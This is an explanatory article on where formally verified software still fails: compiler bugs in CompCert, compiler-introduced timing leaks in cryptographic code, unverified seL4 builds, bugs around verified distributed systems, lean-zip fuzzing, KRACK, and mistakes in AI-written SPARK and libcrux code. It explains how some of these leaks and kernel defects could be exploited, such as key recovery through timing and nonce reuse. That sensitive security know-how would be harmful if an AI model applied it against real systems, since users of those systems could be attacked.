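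Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was no exception at first. One of the programs that it miscompiled for PowerPC processors was a function that returns the value of this comparison:

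−1 ≤ (1 && x)

The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it treated the signed comparison as unsigned, which made −1 a very large number. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of C's implicit type conversions.

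Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC. Some instructions have only 16 bits for an offset, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate offsets that did not fit. The assembler rejected them, so no wrong program resulted.

Csmith found bugs in the middle stages, where the optimisations are, of every compiler it tested except CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, among other features. But its designers aimed it at the middle stages, so finding no bugs there in CompCert is strong evidence for the proof.

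### Later bugs in CompCert

Developers have since found more bugs in CompCert, and Monniaux and Boulmé report that none were in the verified parts. Most were in the last stages, which expand and print instructions. On four types of processor, CompCert sometimes generated wrong code for copying a block of memory because it tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same. Affected programs compiled, assembled and linked without warning. In the CompCert-KVX version, the printing code wrote "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result for every bit. Tests with random programs exposed the mistake.

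Some of the errors were in the models. For three types of processor, the descriptions of certain pseudo-instructions left out registers that those instructions overwrite. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers, so the code it produced was correct. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have generated wrong code.

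CompCert-KVX's model of its processor contained a similar mistake about speculative loads, which return 0 instead of stopping the program if an address is invalid. The processor treats an address as invalid only if its whole memory page is inaccessible. The model also treated addresses just past the end of a variable as invalid, so it returned 0 where the real processor returns whatever is stored there. The proofs succeeded despite this mistake, which the developers later corrected.

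None of these reports describes an attack. Attackers seldom choose the source code their victims compile, so a miscompilation helps them only if the victim's program contains the unusual construct and the resulting error weakens its security. Timing leaks are a more serious problem, because a compiler can introduce them while working as intended.

### Why a correct translation can leak

CompCert's theorem concerns input, output and termination. An attacker who measures time may learn which branches a program takes and which addresses it uses, and the theorem allows the compiler to change both. For example, a PIN checker that compares all four digits has the same input, output and termination as one that stops at the first mismatch, so a compiler could turn the first checker into the second and still satisfy the theorem.

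A smaller example comes from ML-KEM, the standardised form of the Kyber key-exchange scheme. Suppose a program has a secret bit b and must set r to 1665 if b is 1, and to 0 if b is 0. To avoid a branch, the programmer writes

m ← 0 − b
r ← m AND 1665

In 16-bit arithmetic, 0 − 1 is sixteen ones in binary, so if b is 1, the mask m keeps every bit of 1665. If b is 0, the mask and r are both all zeros. The program carries out the same two operations either way, so it is constant-time.

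An optimiser can work out that b has only two possible values. The mask therefore has only two as well, and r must be either 0 or 1665. On many processors, the compiler's rules of thumb predict that a branch will be faster than the arithmetic, so it generates

r ← 0
if b = 1:
r ← 1665

Both versions compute the same r for every b, so a proof of semantic correctness would accept the change. But the second version takes its branch only when b is 1. The sequence of observations Obs(P, p, s), which was the same for both values of the secret bit b, now differs between them and reveals b.

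### The leak in the ML-KEM reference code

In June, *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reported that versions 15 to 18 of Clang, LLVM's C compiler, turned the masking shown above into a branch in the real code. The affected function spreads a secret 256-bit message over 256 numbers. The branch appeared at several compiler settings, including the one that minimises program size. The usual settings for speed produced both a branching version and a version that handles several numbers at once, and the program seemed to choose the second, which is safe, when it ran.

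According to PQShield, the company where Purnal worked, an attacker can use even this small timing difference to test guesses about what a chosen message decrypts to, and enough of these tests reveal the key. The difference is small relative to a whole ML-KEM decryption, which takes more than 100,000 clock cycles and calls the function only once. Purnal's demonstration still recovered a complete ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes on a laptop, by timing whole decryptions from another program on the same machine.

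Neither the reference code nor Clang was formally verified. But the code followed the constant-time rules, so a proof about the C source would have succeeded without removing the leak. Michael Scott, replying to Purnal, gave an example involving verified code. Fiat-Crypto, which generates cryptographic C code together with a proof of correctness, produces a branch-free function for choosing between two values. When Scott compiled this function with Clang for 64-bit RISC-V, the compiled code contained a branch.

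The Kyber team moved the selection into a separate file so that the compiler could no longer infer that the flag was always 0 or 1. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether this would fail under link-time optimisation, which works across files. He preferred to combine the value with a variable that is always zero but C requires the compiler to treat as changeable. That also relies on compiler writers not finding a way around it, and he considered assembly code the most convincing protection.

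### How often compilers add leaks

The ML-KEM case is not isolated. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, for six types of processor, at seven optimisation levels. They then ran the programs with different secret keys and looked for differences in the branches taken and the memory addresses used. After filtering out, as well as they could, leaks that were already in the source, they found secret-dependent branches in 429 of 5,716 compiled libraries (7.5%) and secret-dependent memory accesses in 368 (6.4%).

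One of the libraries was HACL*, despite the proof that its source code is constant-time. One of its functions uses a mask to choose between two values. When compiling for RISC-V and 32-bit x86, LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced the mask with branches at every optimisation level except the lowest. For 32-bit Arm and MIPS, some settings instead produced code that computes the address of the chosen value and reads only that value, which leaks the choice through the cache.

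Schneider and colleagues did not try to exploit these leaks, and some may be harmless. The most widely used processors were less affected, possibly because developers pay more attention to them. However, the tests could not show that a program had no leaks.

*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, 2025) tested CompCert and other compilers. Across all compilers, 1,845 of 12,917 test cases leaked, though many of these programs used secret-dependent table lookups in their source. Tests on small pieces of code show the compiler's effect more clearly. About a third of the pieces that looked constant-time in C produced at least one leaking program, while 56% of the pieces that leaked in C produced a program that did not. CompCert had fewer violations than most other compilers, but only because it could compile fewer of the pieces, so the study does not show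 that it is safer.

In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced leaks through GCC and LLVM step by step to find which optimisations caused them. One leak was in the RSA code of BearSSL, a library written to be constant-time. The code uses the masked table lookup described earlier. LLVM first converted the masking into a choice between two values. That was still safe, because many processors have a conditional move instruction that makes this choice without a branch. But the choice was the same throughout an inner loop, so another optimisation moved it outside the loop, and the compiled code then skipped the loop for every unwanted entry.

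With that optimisation turned off, the compiler rewrote the loop to handle several numbers at once, which also produced a branch. With that turned off too, a later stage replaced the conditional move with a branch that it estimated would be faster. The program became constant-time only when all three optimisations were disabled.

Geimer and Maurice found that turning off a few optimisations removed every leak that the compilers had added to the constant-time programs in their tests, with an average slowdown of at most 3.3%. Developers can do this without changing their code, but the list of harmful optimisations may be incomplete, and a new compiler version could add another.

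### Compilers that preserve constant-time code

A stronger response is to prove that the compiler never adds such a leak. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues did this for a modified version of CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020). They extended the formal definitions of CompCert's languages so that each step also records what it leaks. They then proved that a constant-time source program always compiles to a constant-time program.

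The compiled program need not leak the same things as the source. For instance, a compiler that runs out of registers has to store some values in memory, which adds memory accesses. These are allowed as long as their addresses do not depend on secrets. Changing a mask to a branch is not allowed, because it makes the observations depend on the secret. Barthe and colleagues reused much of CompCert's correctness proof.

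The result covers only the leaks in its model. Blazy (2022), in *Semantic preservation of constant-time policies during compilation*, lists these as branch conditions and memory accesses, which leaves out instructions whose duration depends on their operands. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports that at lower optimisation levels, compilers translated divisions by a constant in Kyber and HQC, another key-exchange scheme, into such variable-time instructions, creating exploitable vulnerabilities. Its own proofs, which reach down to RISC-V instructions, treat a division as leaking its operands. A programmer who wants to divide a secret must therefore write the calculation another way, and can prove that version constant-time.

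Security under speculative execution requires a further theorem. Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, point out that the earlier proofs for CompCert and Jasmin covered only ordinary constant-time, and that compilers often weaken or discard side-channel protections. *VellSSLH* (2026) brings machine-checked protection against the basic form of Spectre to LLVM, in more than 337,000 lines of Rocq. The proof covers LLVM's intermediate language, but the paper gives only a conditional argument for the back end, which turns that language into machine instructions. One of the three harmful changes in BearSSL occurred in the back end.

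Few developers use compilers with such proofs. Geimer and Maurice attribute this to the compilers' limited support for different processors and to the slower programs they produce. Common libraries and Linux distributions use GCC and LLVM, which give programmers no way to mark a value as secret. Earlier attempts to add constant-time features to LLVM went unmaintained. *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (Alexandre, 2025) describes a new attempt, which the security company Trail of Bits presented in October 2025.

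### Checking the compiled program instead

seL4's developers use an ordinary compiler and check what it produces. After GCC has compiled the kernel, a set of automatic tools proves that the binary does what the C code means, according to the same definition of C that the kernel's other proofs use. A mistake by the compiler or the linker would make this proof fail. CompCert's theorem covers every program it compiles, whereas seL4's check has to run again for each new binary.

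Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, on why seL4 was not compiled with CompCert. CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and nobody could be certain that the two proofs made the same assumptions about C. If the assumptions differed, seL4 compiled with CompCert could fail even though both proofs were valid.

The check is available only for some types of processor, and only if the developer builds the kernel with suitable compiler settings. On other builds, the compiler and linker remain in the trusted computing base. The seL4 Foundation also acknowledges that two of the check's tools, the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, do not offer the same assurance as Isabelle/HOL.

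The binary check does not prevent the leaks that compilers add to cryptographic code. It compares what the C code and the binary compute, so a binary would pass even if the compiler had turned a mask into a branch.

Developers of cryptographic software can test the binary for branches and memory addresses that depend on secret values. Bernstein recommends automating this with TIMECOP, which tracks secret values through a running program. TIMECOP can miss a leak on a path that the program did not take during the test.

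The other option is to leave out the compiler. The library s2n-bignum contains assembly code for X25519, a widely used method of key exchange, with a machine-checked proof that the instructions compute the right result for every input. Bernstein argues that such proofs are easier for assembly than for C, because C's rules are so complicated. The proof doesn't show that the code runs in constant time, but Bernstein says this is not hard to check when no compiler can change the code afterwards. However, developers have to write and verify the code again for each type of processor.

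## Unverified configurations and code around a verified core

The same cost limits how much of seL4 its developers can verify. Anyone who builds the kernel chooses a processor, a board and a set of features. These choices determine which code the kernel includes, and only some of the resulting kernels have a proof. Even a verified build depends on devices, boot code and libraries outside the proof. The defects below come from bug reports, audits and tests by developers and researchers, not from attacks on systems in use.

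### One name, many builds

seL4 runs on boards with Arm, RISC-V and x86 processors. seL4's *Supported platforms* gives the verification status of each board, and both the depth of the proof and the properties it covers vary. Verifying the kernel takes longer than programming it, so the verified configurations are fewer and more specific than the builds that users can choose, as the seL4 Foundation explains. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, listed five RISC-V platforms that run seL4, only one of which had had a verified configuration the year before.

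By November 2025, every Arm platform that seL4 supports had at least one verified configuration, but other builds for the same board may have no proof. According to seL4's own list of caveats, the functional-correctness proof for 64-bit x86 applies only to builds without VT-x, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, and without VT-d, which restricts the memory that devices can reach. On 64-bit Arm, the proof applies only with the hypervisor extensions on. No build that runs one kernel on several cores has a proof.

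The seL4 build system has an option, on by default, that blocks settings that would compromise the proof. The documentation warns that enabling it "does NOT imply you are using a verified kernel". A user can leave the option on and still build for a board that has no proof.

### Two defects in virtualisation builds

seL4's developers fixed two critical defects in x86 builds with VT-x within eight months. In these builds, the kernel represents each virtual processor as an object called a VCPU. An ordinary user-level program, the virtual machine monitor, uses VCPUs to run a guest operating system.

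The release notes for seL4 14.0.0, dated 25 November 2025, describe a defect in versions 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 that let a program crash the whole system. The kernel kept incorrect records of its VCPU objects, so a program could trigger the crash by creating several VCPUs from the same piece of memory, or by mixing certain deletions and creations. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform on seL4, reported and fixed the defect.

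To exploit the defect, an attacker would need one capability for untyped memory, which is raw memory that a program may turn into kernel objects, and another for a CNode, which is a table of capabilities. Systems with a fixed set of components, built with Microkit or CAmkES, generally give their components neither. In systems that create programs as they run, the components that manage memory commonly have both. The developers point out that only trusted components should have both, which makes the defect much harder to exploit in a well-designed system.

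The defect fixed in seL4 16.0.0 in July 2026 was more dangerous. It affected versions 13.0.0, 14.0.0 and 15.0.0 when built for 64-bit guests. If the processor failed to enter a virtual machine, a malicious monitor and guest could together make the kernel jump to an address they chose. They could then run any code in kernel mode, with full control of the machine.

The attacker needs a VCPU capability, which the monitor usually has, and a cooperating guest. A guest alone cannot cause the failure, so an attacker inside one would first have to take over the monitor. But these builds did not confine a compromised monitor, even though seL4 is supposed to confine it like any other program.

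A proof of these builds would probably have exposed the incorrect VCPU records, because proving functional correctness includes showing that the kernel does not crash. It might not have exposed the second defect, which was in restore_vmx. That function contains assembly, which seL4's proofs assume is correct.

Similar defects had appeared before. seL4 13.0.0, released in July 2024, fixed a crash that affected only Arm builds combining virtualisation with several cores. Later in 2026, the developers devoted much of version 17.0.0 to fixing unverified configurations and auditing the unproved code in verified ones. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues.

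### Bugs found by extending the proofs

When the developers extend the proofs to a feature that users already have, they often find bugs in it. The largest recent extension is to MCS, a configuration for mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical programs share a processor. MCS required wide-ranging changes to the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, announced on 29 June that it had proved MCS functionally correct on RISC-V. The proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress.

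According to the release notes for version 16.0.0, these proofs uncovered several of the issues fixed in that release, but the notes don't specify which ones. The MCS fixes include adding a missing check on a queue and adding missing information to two error reports.

An earlier proof exposed a bug in how seL4 handles virtual timers on 64-bit Arm. When the kernel switches from a running guest to the ordinary program that manages it, that program can change the guest's timer registers. When the kernel switched back to the guest, it sometimes restored the old values and overwrote the program's changes. Ryan Barry discovered the bug while working on the integrity proof, and Alison Felizzi found it independently.

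By then, Proofcraft had already completed the functional-correctness proof for 64-bit Arm. Either the specification allowed the changes to disappear, or the mistake was in one of the proof's assumptions. In both cases, proving a further property exposed behaviour that the first proof had not ruled out.

### Devices that bypass the kernel

seL4's proofs have to assume that DMA devices access only the memory they are supposed to. For example, a network card's driver is an ordinary program that tells the card where to put the next packet by writing a physical address into one of the card's registers. The kernel decides whether the driver may use that register, but it does not check the address.

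If the driver supplies an address in the kernel's memory, the card will write the packet there. Page tables don't prevent this, because the memory management unit checks the processor's accesses, not the card's. A faulty or malicious card could also write to the kernel's memory even if its driver were correct.

According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel can't in general prevent devices from overwriting its memory through direct memory access (DMA), so each system's builders have to check the assumption that this won't happen. They can deny every program access to devices capable of DMA, which is sometimes enough for a simple system. Otherwise, they must trust the drivers and the devices, or confine the devices with an IOMMU such as VT-d.

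The seL4 proofs exclude IOMMUs, both Intel's VT-d and Arm's SMMU. Users therefore have to choose between a verified kernel whose devices they must trust and an unverified one that can confine them. The unverified kernel may well be safer against a malicious device. Gernot Heiser's abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit mentions work on a clean model for IOMMU support.

Verifying the drivers is another way to meet the assumption. At the same summit, Michal Podhradsky of Galois described doing this for an existing Ethernet driver written in C. The team also reconstructed a model of the device from the datasheet for similar Intel hardware and verified that model. It replaced seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications.

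A proof about a driver is only as reliable as its model of the device. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney notes that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete, so a driver can follow the datasheet and still misuse the device. Instead of relying on datasheets, Murphy's project derives the specifications from the circuit designs of an open-source chip and checks those designs for faults at the same time. Most manufacturers do not publish their designs, so this would be hard to repeat for ordinary network cards.

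### Boot code and firmware

seL4's proof starts from a consistent initial state, which the unproved boot code has to produce. Suppose the boot code misreads the machine's memory map and gives the first program a capability for memory that the kernel also uses. The program can then overwrite the kernel using authority that it legitimately holds. The kernel's later checks may all work as specified, but they rely on records that were wrong from the start.

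Version 16.0.0 added checks on the memory regions that the kernel receives at boot on Arm and RISC-V, and on a table that firmware supplies on x86. The developers list these as ordinary improvements, not as fixes for security defects.

Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality proposed a larger change at the summit. seL4's boot code currently determines how to find the machine's resources and which capabilities to create. Schwyn would move this logic into a separate program, which would run first and give the kernel a list of resources. This would separate verified from unverified code more cleanly and make it easier to specify the state the kernel requires at startup. The separate program could still contain the same errors, though, and the system would still depend on it.

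Proofcraft has also started a proof of system initialisation on 64-bit Arm. In this stage, after the kernel has booted, an initial program sets up the other programs and distributes capabilities to them.

Firmware runs even earlier than the kernel's boot code. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic's researchers found the flaw with an internal AI model and helped patch it, but they warn that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. An attacker who controls the firmware can change a kernel before it starts, and a proof about the original kernel does not apply to the altered one.

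Smaller firmware reduces the amount of code that has to be trusted. Alexander Weidinger of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, reported doing this for seL4 running inside a hardware-protected virtual machine. The team replaced the firmware EDK II and the boot loader GRUB 2 with qboot, a minimal boot loader.

### What the manual describes and what the proof covers

Application developers usually learn what seL4's system calls do from its reference manual, which is in English. As Sison points out, nobody has yet proved that the kernel's formal specification has the properties a reader of the manual would expect.

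One can write such an expectation as a Hoare triple:

{P} call {Q}

This means that if P is true before the call, and the call returns, Q is true afterwards. For example, suppose a program calls seL4_Recv to wait for a signal. Its developer would expect that when the call returns, the program has received a signal, and the kernel has not changed anything else the program can see that the developer expects to stay the same.

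If a signal is already waiting, seL4_Recv enters the kernel only once. Even for this case, Sison's group had to prove new facts about the specification, because the existing ones were too general. They also had to show which parts of the program's state the kernel does not change.

If no signal is waiting, the call involves several entries into the kernel. The first entry blocks the program. Any finite number of unrelated system calls and interrupts may follow before another program calls seL4_Signal and unblocks it. Proving the triple requires combining all these entries and showing that the unrelated ones do not interfere. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had done this for a call that waits for another program. The Verve project's verified core offered only calls that do not block, and CertiKOS verified a call that waits for input or output.

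This gap already affects other proofs. Paturel and colleagues verified the main message-handling loop of Microkit, but they had to assume that seL4's system calls satisfied certain triples. If one of those assumptions is false, Microkit could fail even though its proof and the kernel's are valid. In 2026, Sison reported that the missing proofs were almost complete for some cases.

The release notes contain small examples of such mismatches. Before version 14.0.0, a call that sets a thread's scheduling parameters made more lenient checks than the manual described. Until 16.0.0, two library functions for reading and writing a thread's registers ignored the argument for how many to copy and always copied all of them. The developers don't list either as a security defect, but a program can be vulnerable if its developer relies on a documented check that the kernel doesn't make.

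### Sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how much can go wrong around verified code in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to cooperate despite crashes and lost messages. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data under the weaker guarantee that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

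Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation to identify what each system assumed, then tried to find cases where an assumption failed. They also built a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned unexpected errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all:

| System | Code size (lines) | Interface code | Specification | Verification tools |
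|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 108,000 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

The interface code connects the verified protocol to the network, the disk and the clients. Five of its 11 bugs concerned communication, three disk operations and three resource limits. Nine could make a server crash or hang.

The bug most obviously useful to an attacker let a client of Verdi inject commands. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands and their arguments, but mishandled these characters inside an argument. A client could therefore send one request that the server treated as several. The server then sent more replies than the client expected, so later requests received the wrong answers. Verdi's theorem covers how servers process the commands they receive, so a server could process an injected command without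 violating the theorem.

Other bugs could cause failures without an attacker. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar sent updates over a network protocol that may deliver a packet twice, and it applied the update each time it arrived, so an old value could overwrite a newer one.

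One of the crashes happened in code generated from Verdi's verified source. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another used a recursive function to list the missing requests and ran out of stack memory. The function would have computed the right list given enough memory, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

Three bugs in IronFleet's verification tools affected whether developers could trust a successful check. The package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool read only the first part of the output, which reported no errors, and missed the later crash message. As a result, it accepted and compiled any program, even one that asserted something false. The third bug caused an interrupted check to report that the files had passed. None of these bugs was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs.

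Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated a specification bug in IronFleet by changing seven lines of the program so that it could carry out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this omission and did not consider preventing repeated requests part of the guarantee, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Chapar's specification bug was in a test program, where one check repeated a condition that the program had just tested and so could never fail.

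One way to find specification bugs like IronFleet's is to damage a program deliberately and see whether the proof fails. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated this in *MutDafny* for programs in Dafny, the language IronFleet is written in. They examined 284 damaged programs that still passed verification and found five real specifications that were too weak.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are mistakes in how a system carries out its protocol. They found none in the verified systems, while one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But protocol bugs are common even in mature systems, so finding none is good evidence that the proofs worked.

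They explain this as a form of redundancy. A verified part can break a proved property only if it contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verification tools, hides it. A single mistake in the interface code is enough to cause a failure. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and they found no interface bugs in it.

The study gives weaker evidence about where else bugs might be. It excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so it could not show that these are safer than the interface code. It also covered only three prototypes, and nobody can know how many bugs it missed. But most of the bugs it found were easy to test for. A toolkit that the researchers built to test the interfaces, specifications and tools detected 13 of the 16.

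### Fuzzing lean-zip

A test from April 2026 shows how a bug in unproved application code can expose one in the software underneath. Its target was lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test and gives one of the main theorems. For every byte array d and every compression level k, if d is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB), then

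decompress(compress(d, k)) = ok(d).

The theorem means that decompressing data compressed by lean-zip succeeds and returns the original data. It alone does not determine what happens to a file that lean-zip did not compress, such as one made by an attacker. It would hold even if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged. Other lean-zip proofs cover details of the compression format and its checksums.

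The experimenter removed all theorems, specifications and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent testing the code, would not learn that it was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and archive unpacking. It also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known vulnerabilities in zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code in 105,823,818 fuzzing runs, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

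One bug was in lean-zip's code for unpacking ZIP archives, which had no proofs. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it. lean-zip used this size as the amount of data to read, without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive could list a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip would run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the size first.

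The second bug was an integer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + n bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. It calculates this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, the result is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

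The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, too few even for its own records, and then lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever lies next in memory. An attacker could trigger this bug through the unchecked size in a ZIP archive, so a check in the archive code would have blocked both problems in lean-zip. An attacker could still trigger it in other Lean programs that let the attacker choose how much to read. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

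lean-zip's theorems describe the program as written in Lean, but anyone who runs it also depends on Lean's runtime, where the bug was. The runtime is separate from Lean's proof-checking kernel, so the bug does not mean that Lean accepted a false proof, though the kernel has had bugs of its own.

The kirancodes.me post compares the result with the Csmith study, in which CompCert's bugs were also outside its verified parts. It calls the absence of memory errors in lean-zip's verified code the more remarkable finding. This absence is evidence of quality, but the proofs may not be the main reason for it. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors even in programs with no theorems about what they compute. The archive code had no theorems, and the test found a missing check there but no memory error in the code's own logic. A fairer test of the proofs would compare lean-zip with a similar unverified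 Lean program.

The test also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible files, even with 105 million runs. The tools the post lists detect crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour, so they could have missed it if lean-zip had decompressed some files into the wrong data without crashing.

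## Wrong specifications, unfaithful translation and faulty proof checkers

The bugs around lean-zip were in code that had no theorems. A program with a theorem can still be unsafe if the theorem states the wrong thing, describes a translation that differs from the program people run, or has an invalid proof that the proof checker accepted. The cases below are all demonstrations or bug reports by researchers and developers.

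### The Wi-Fi handshake and KRACK

A device joining a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2 exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both sides hold the network's secret and gives them a fresh session key. In 2005, Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved in a formal logic that the session key stays secret and that each side is talking to the party it thinks it is. They wrote the proof by hand, but a proof checker would not have found the gap that mattered later.

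In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens demonstrated key reinstallation attacks, or KRACK, on this handshake. The device installs the session key after it receives the third message, and replies with the fourth. If the reply gets lost, the access point resends the third message and the device reinstalls the same key, which resets its packet counter. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

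The counter supplies the nonce, a number that must never repeat under one key. WPA2 encrypts a packet p by combining it with a string k that depends only on the key and the nonce, so the ciphertext is c = p XOR k. If two packets p₁ and p₂ have the same nonce, then

c₁ XOR c₂ = p₁ XOR p₂,

and an attacker who knows or guesses p₁ can compute p₂.

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack violates neither of the proved properties, because the attacker never learns the session key and can't pose as either side in the handshake. The 2005 model did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. The encryption method had a separate security proof, which assumed that nonces never repeat, but nobody had proved that the handshake ensured this. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger included key installation and packet counters in a model for Tamarin, an automated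 protocol prover, and proved that a patched version of WPA2 resists these attacks.

### Two mistakes in AI-written SPARK code

A specification can also leave out most of what a program is for. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for verification. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and a human supervisor gave them general direction but wrote no code or proofs. The finished software had about 78,000 lines, nearly all written by agents. It was checked with GNATprove, a tool that generates proof obligations, the statements that must hold for the code to meet its specification, and tries to prove them automatically. GNATprove proved all 49,280.

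The properties proved for the hash functions, AES and the X25519 key exchange included functional correctness. For the post-quantum schemes and the network protocols, the proofs covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads beyond the end of an array.

FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum schemes, spreads a secret message over 64 numbers. The smallest version has a 128-bit message, so each number carries two bits. The larger versions have 192-bit and 256-bit messages and need three and four bits per number, but the agent's code used two in every version. Encoding too few bits causes no run-time error, so every proof obligation could still be proved. Test vectors, which are published inputs with known correct outputs, revealed the mistake. The code passed them for the smallest version and failed them for the others.

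The FrodoKEM proof made no claim about which output the encoder should produce. Philipp presents the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it is closer to a missing specification.

The second mistake was in SSH, the protocol for remote logins. Each side computes its session keys by hashing a shared secret K, a hash H of the earlier exchange, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier. Writing ‖ for joining values together, the standard requires the first formula below, and the agent used the second:

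HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ id)
HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ id)

GNATprove again reported no problems. The handshake also succeeded, because it depends on H but not on the final keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed. Philipp warns more generally that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into both its code and its tests.

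These checks caught both mistakes because each one changed the output. Test vectors usually supply the random values, so they would not reveal a program that chose predictable ones. FrodoKEM still took only about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

A longer dispute concerns two Rust libraries from Cryspen, a cryptographic software company. libcrux implements many algorithms, and the Signal messenger's post-quantum protocol uses its version of ML-KEM. hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard way to encrypt messages to the holder of a public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in these libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

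One of the nine was in the counter that hpke-rs uses to make nonces. The counter had 32 bits, and in a Rust program compiled for release, adding 1 to the largest 32-bit number silently gives 0, so the nonces started to repeat after 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages. This is the same failure as in KRACK, and with the common AES-GCM cipher it also lets an attacker forge messages. The nonces repeat only if a single HPKE setup is used for all those messages, so a program that creates a new setup often enough will never reach the limit.

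Other defects among the nine had more immediate effects. A byte-order mistake caused decryption failures in Signal's protocol. According to *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, code for processors without special SHA-3 instructions passed the wrong arguments and produced wrong hashes.

The errors in the specifications are harder to see. ML-KEM shrinks its ciphertexts by squeezing each number from 0 to 3328 into d bits. To decompress a value x, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. One can round a division by N by adding N/2 first and then discarding the remainder, so the correct formula, with ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, is

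⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The libcrux specification added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down, instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The 1664 belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3329. For d = 4 and x = 1, the standard gives ⌊3337/16⌋ = 208, but the specification gave ⌊4993/16⌋ = 312.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which explains this error, slightly overstates it. The post says the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for four of the values, but for d = 11 the two formulas differ on only 640 of 2,048 inputs.

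The Rust code used the right formula, so users got correct results. An attempt to prove that this code met the wrong specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build accepted the module's proofs without checking them, and a status page in the repository listed the module as verified.

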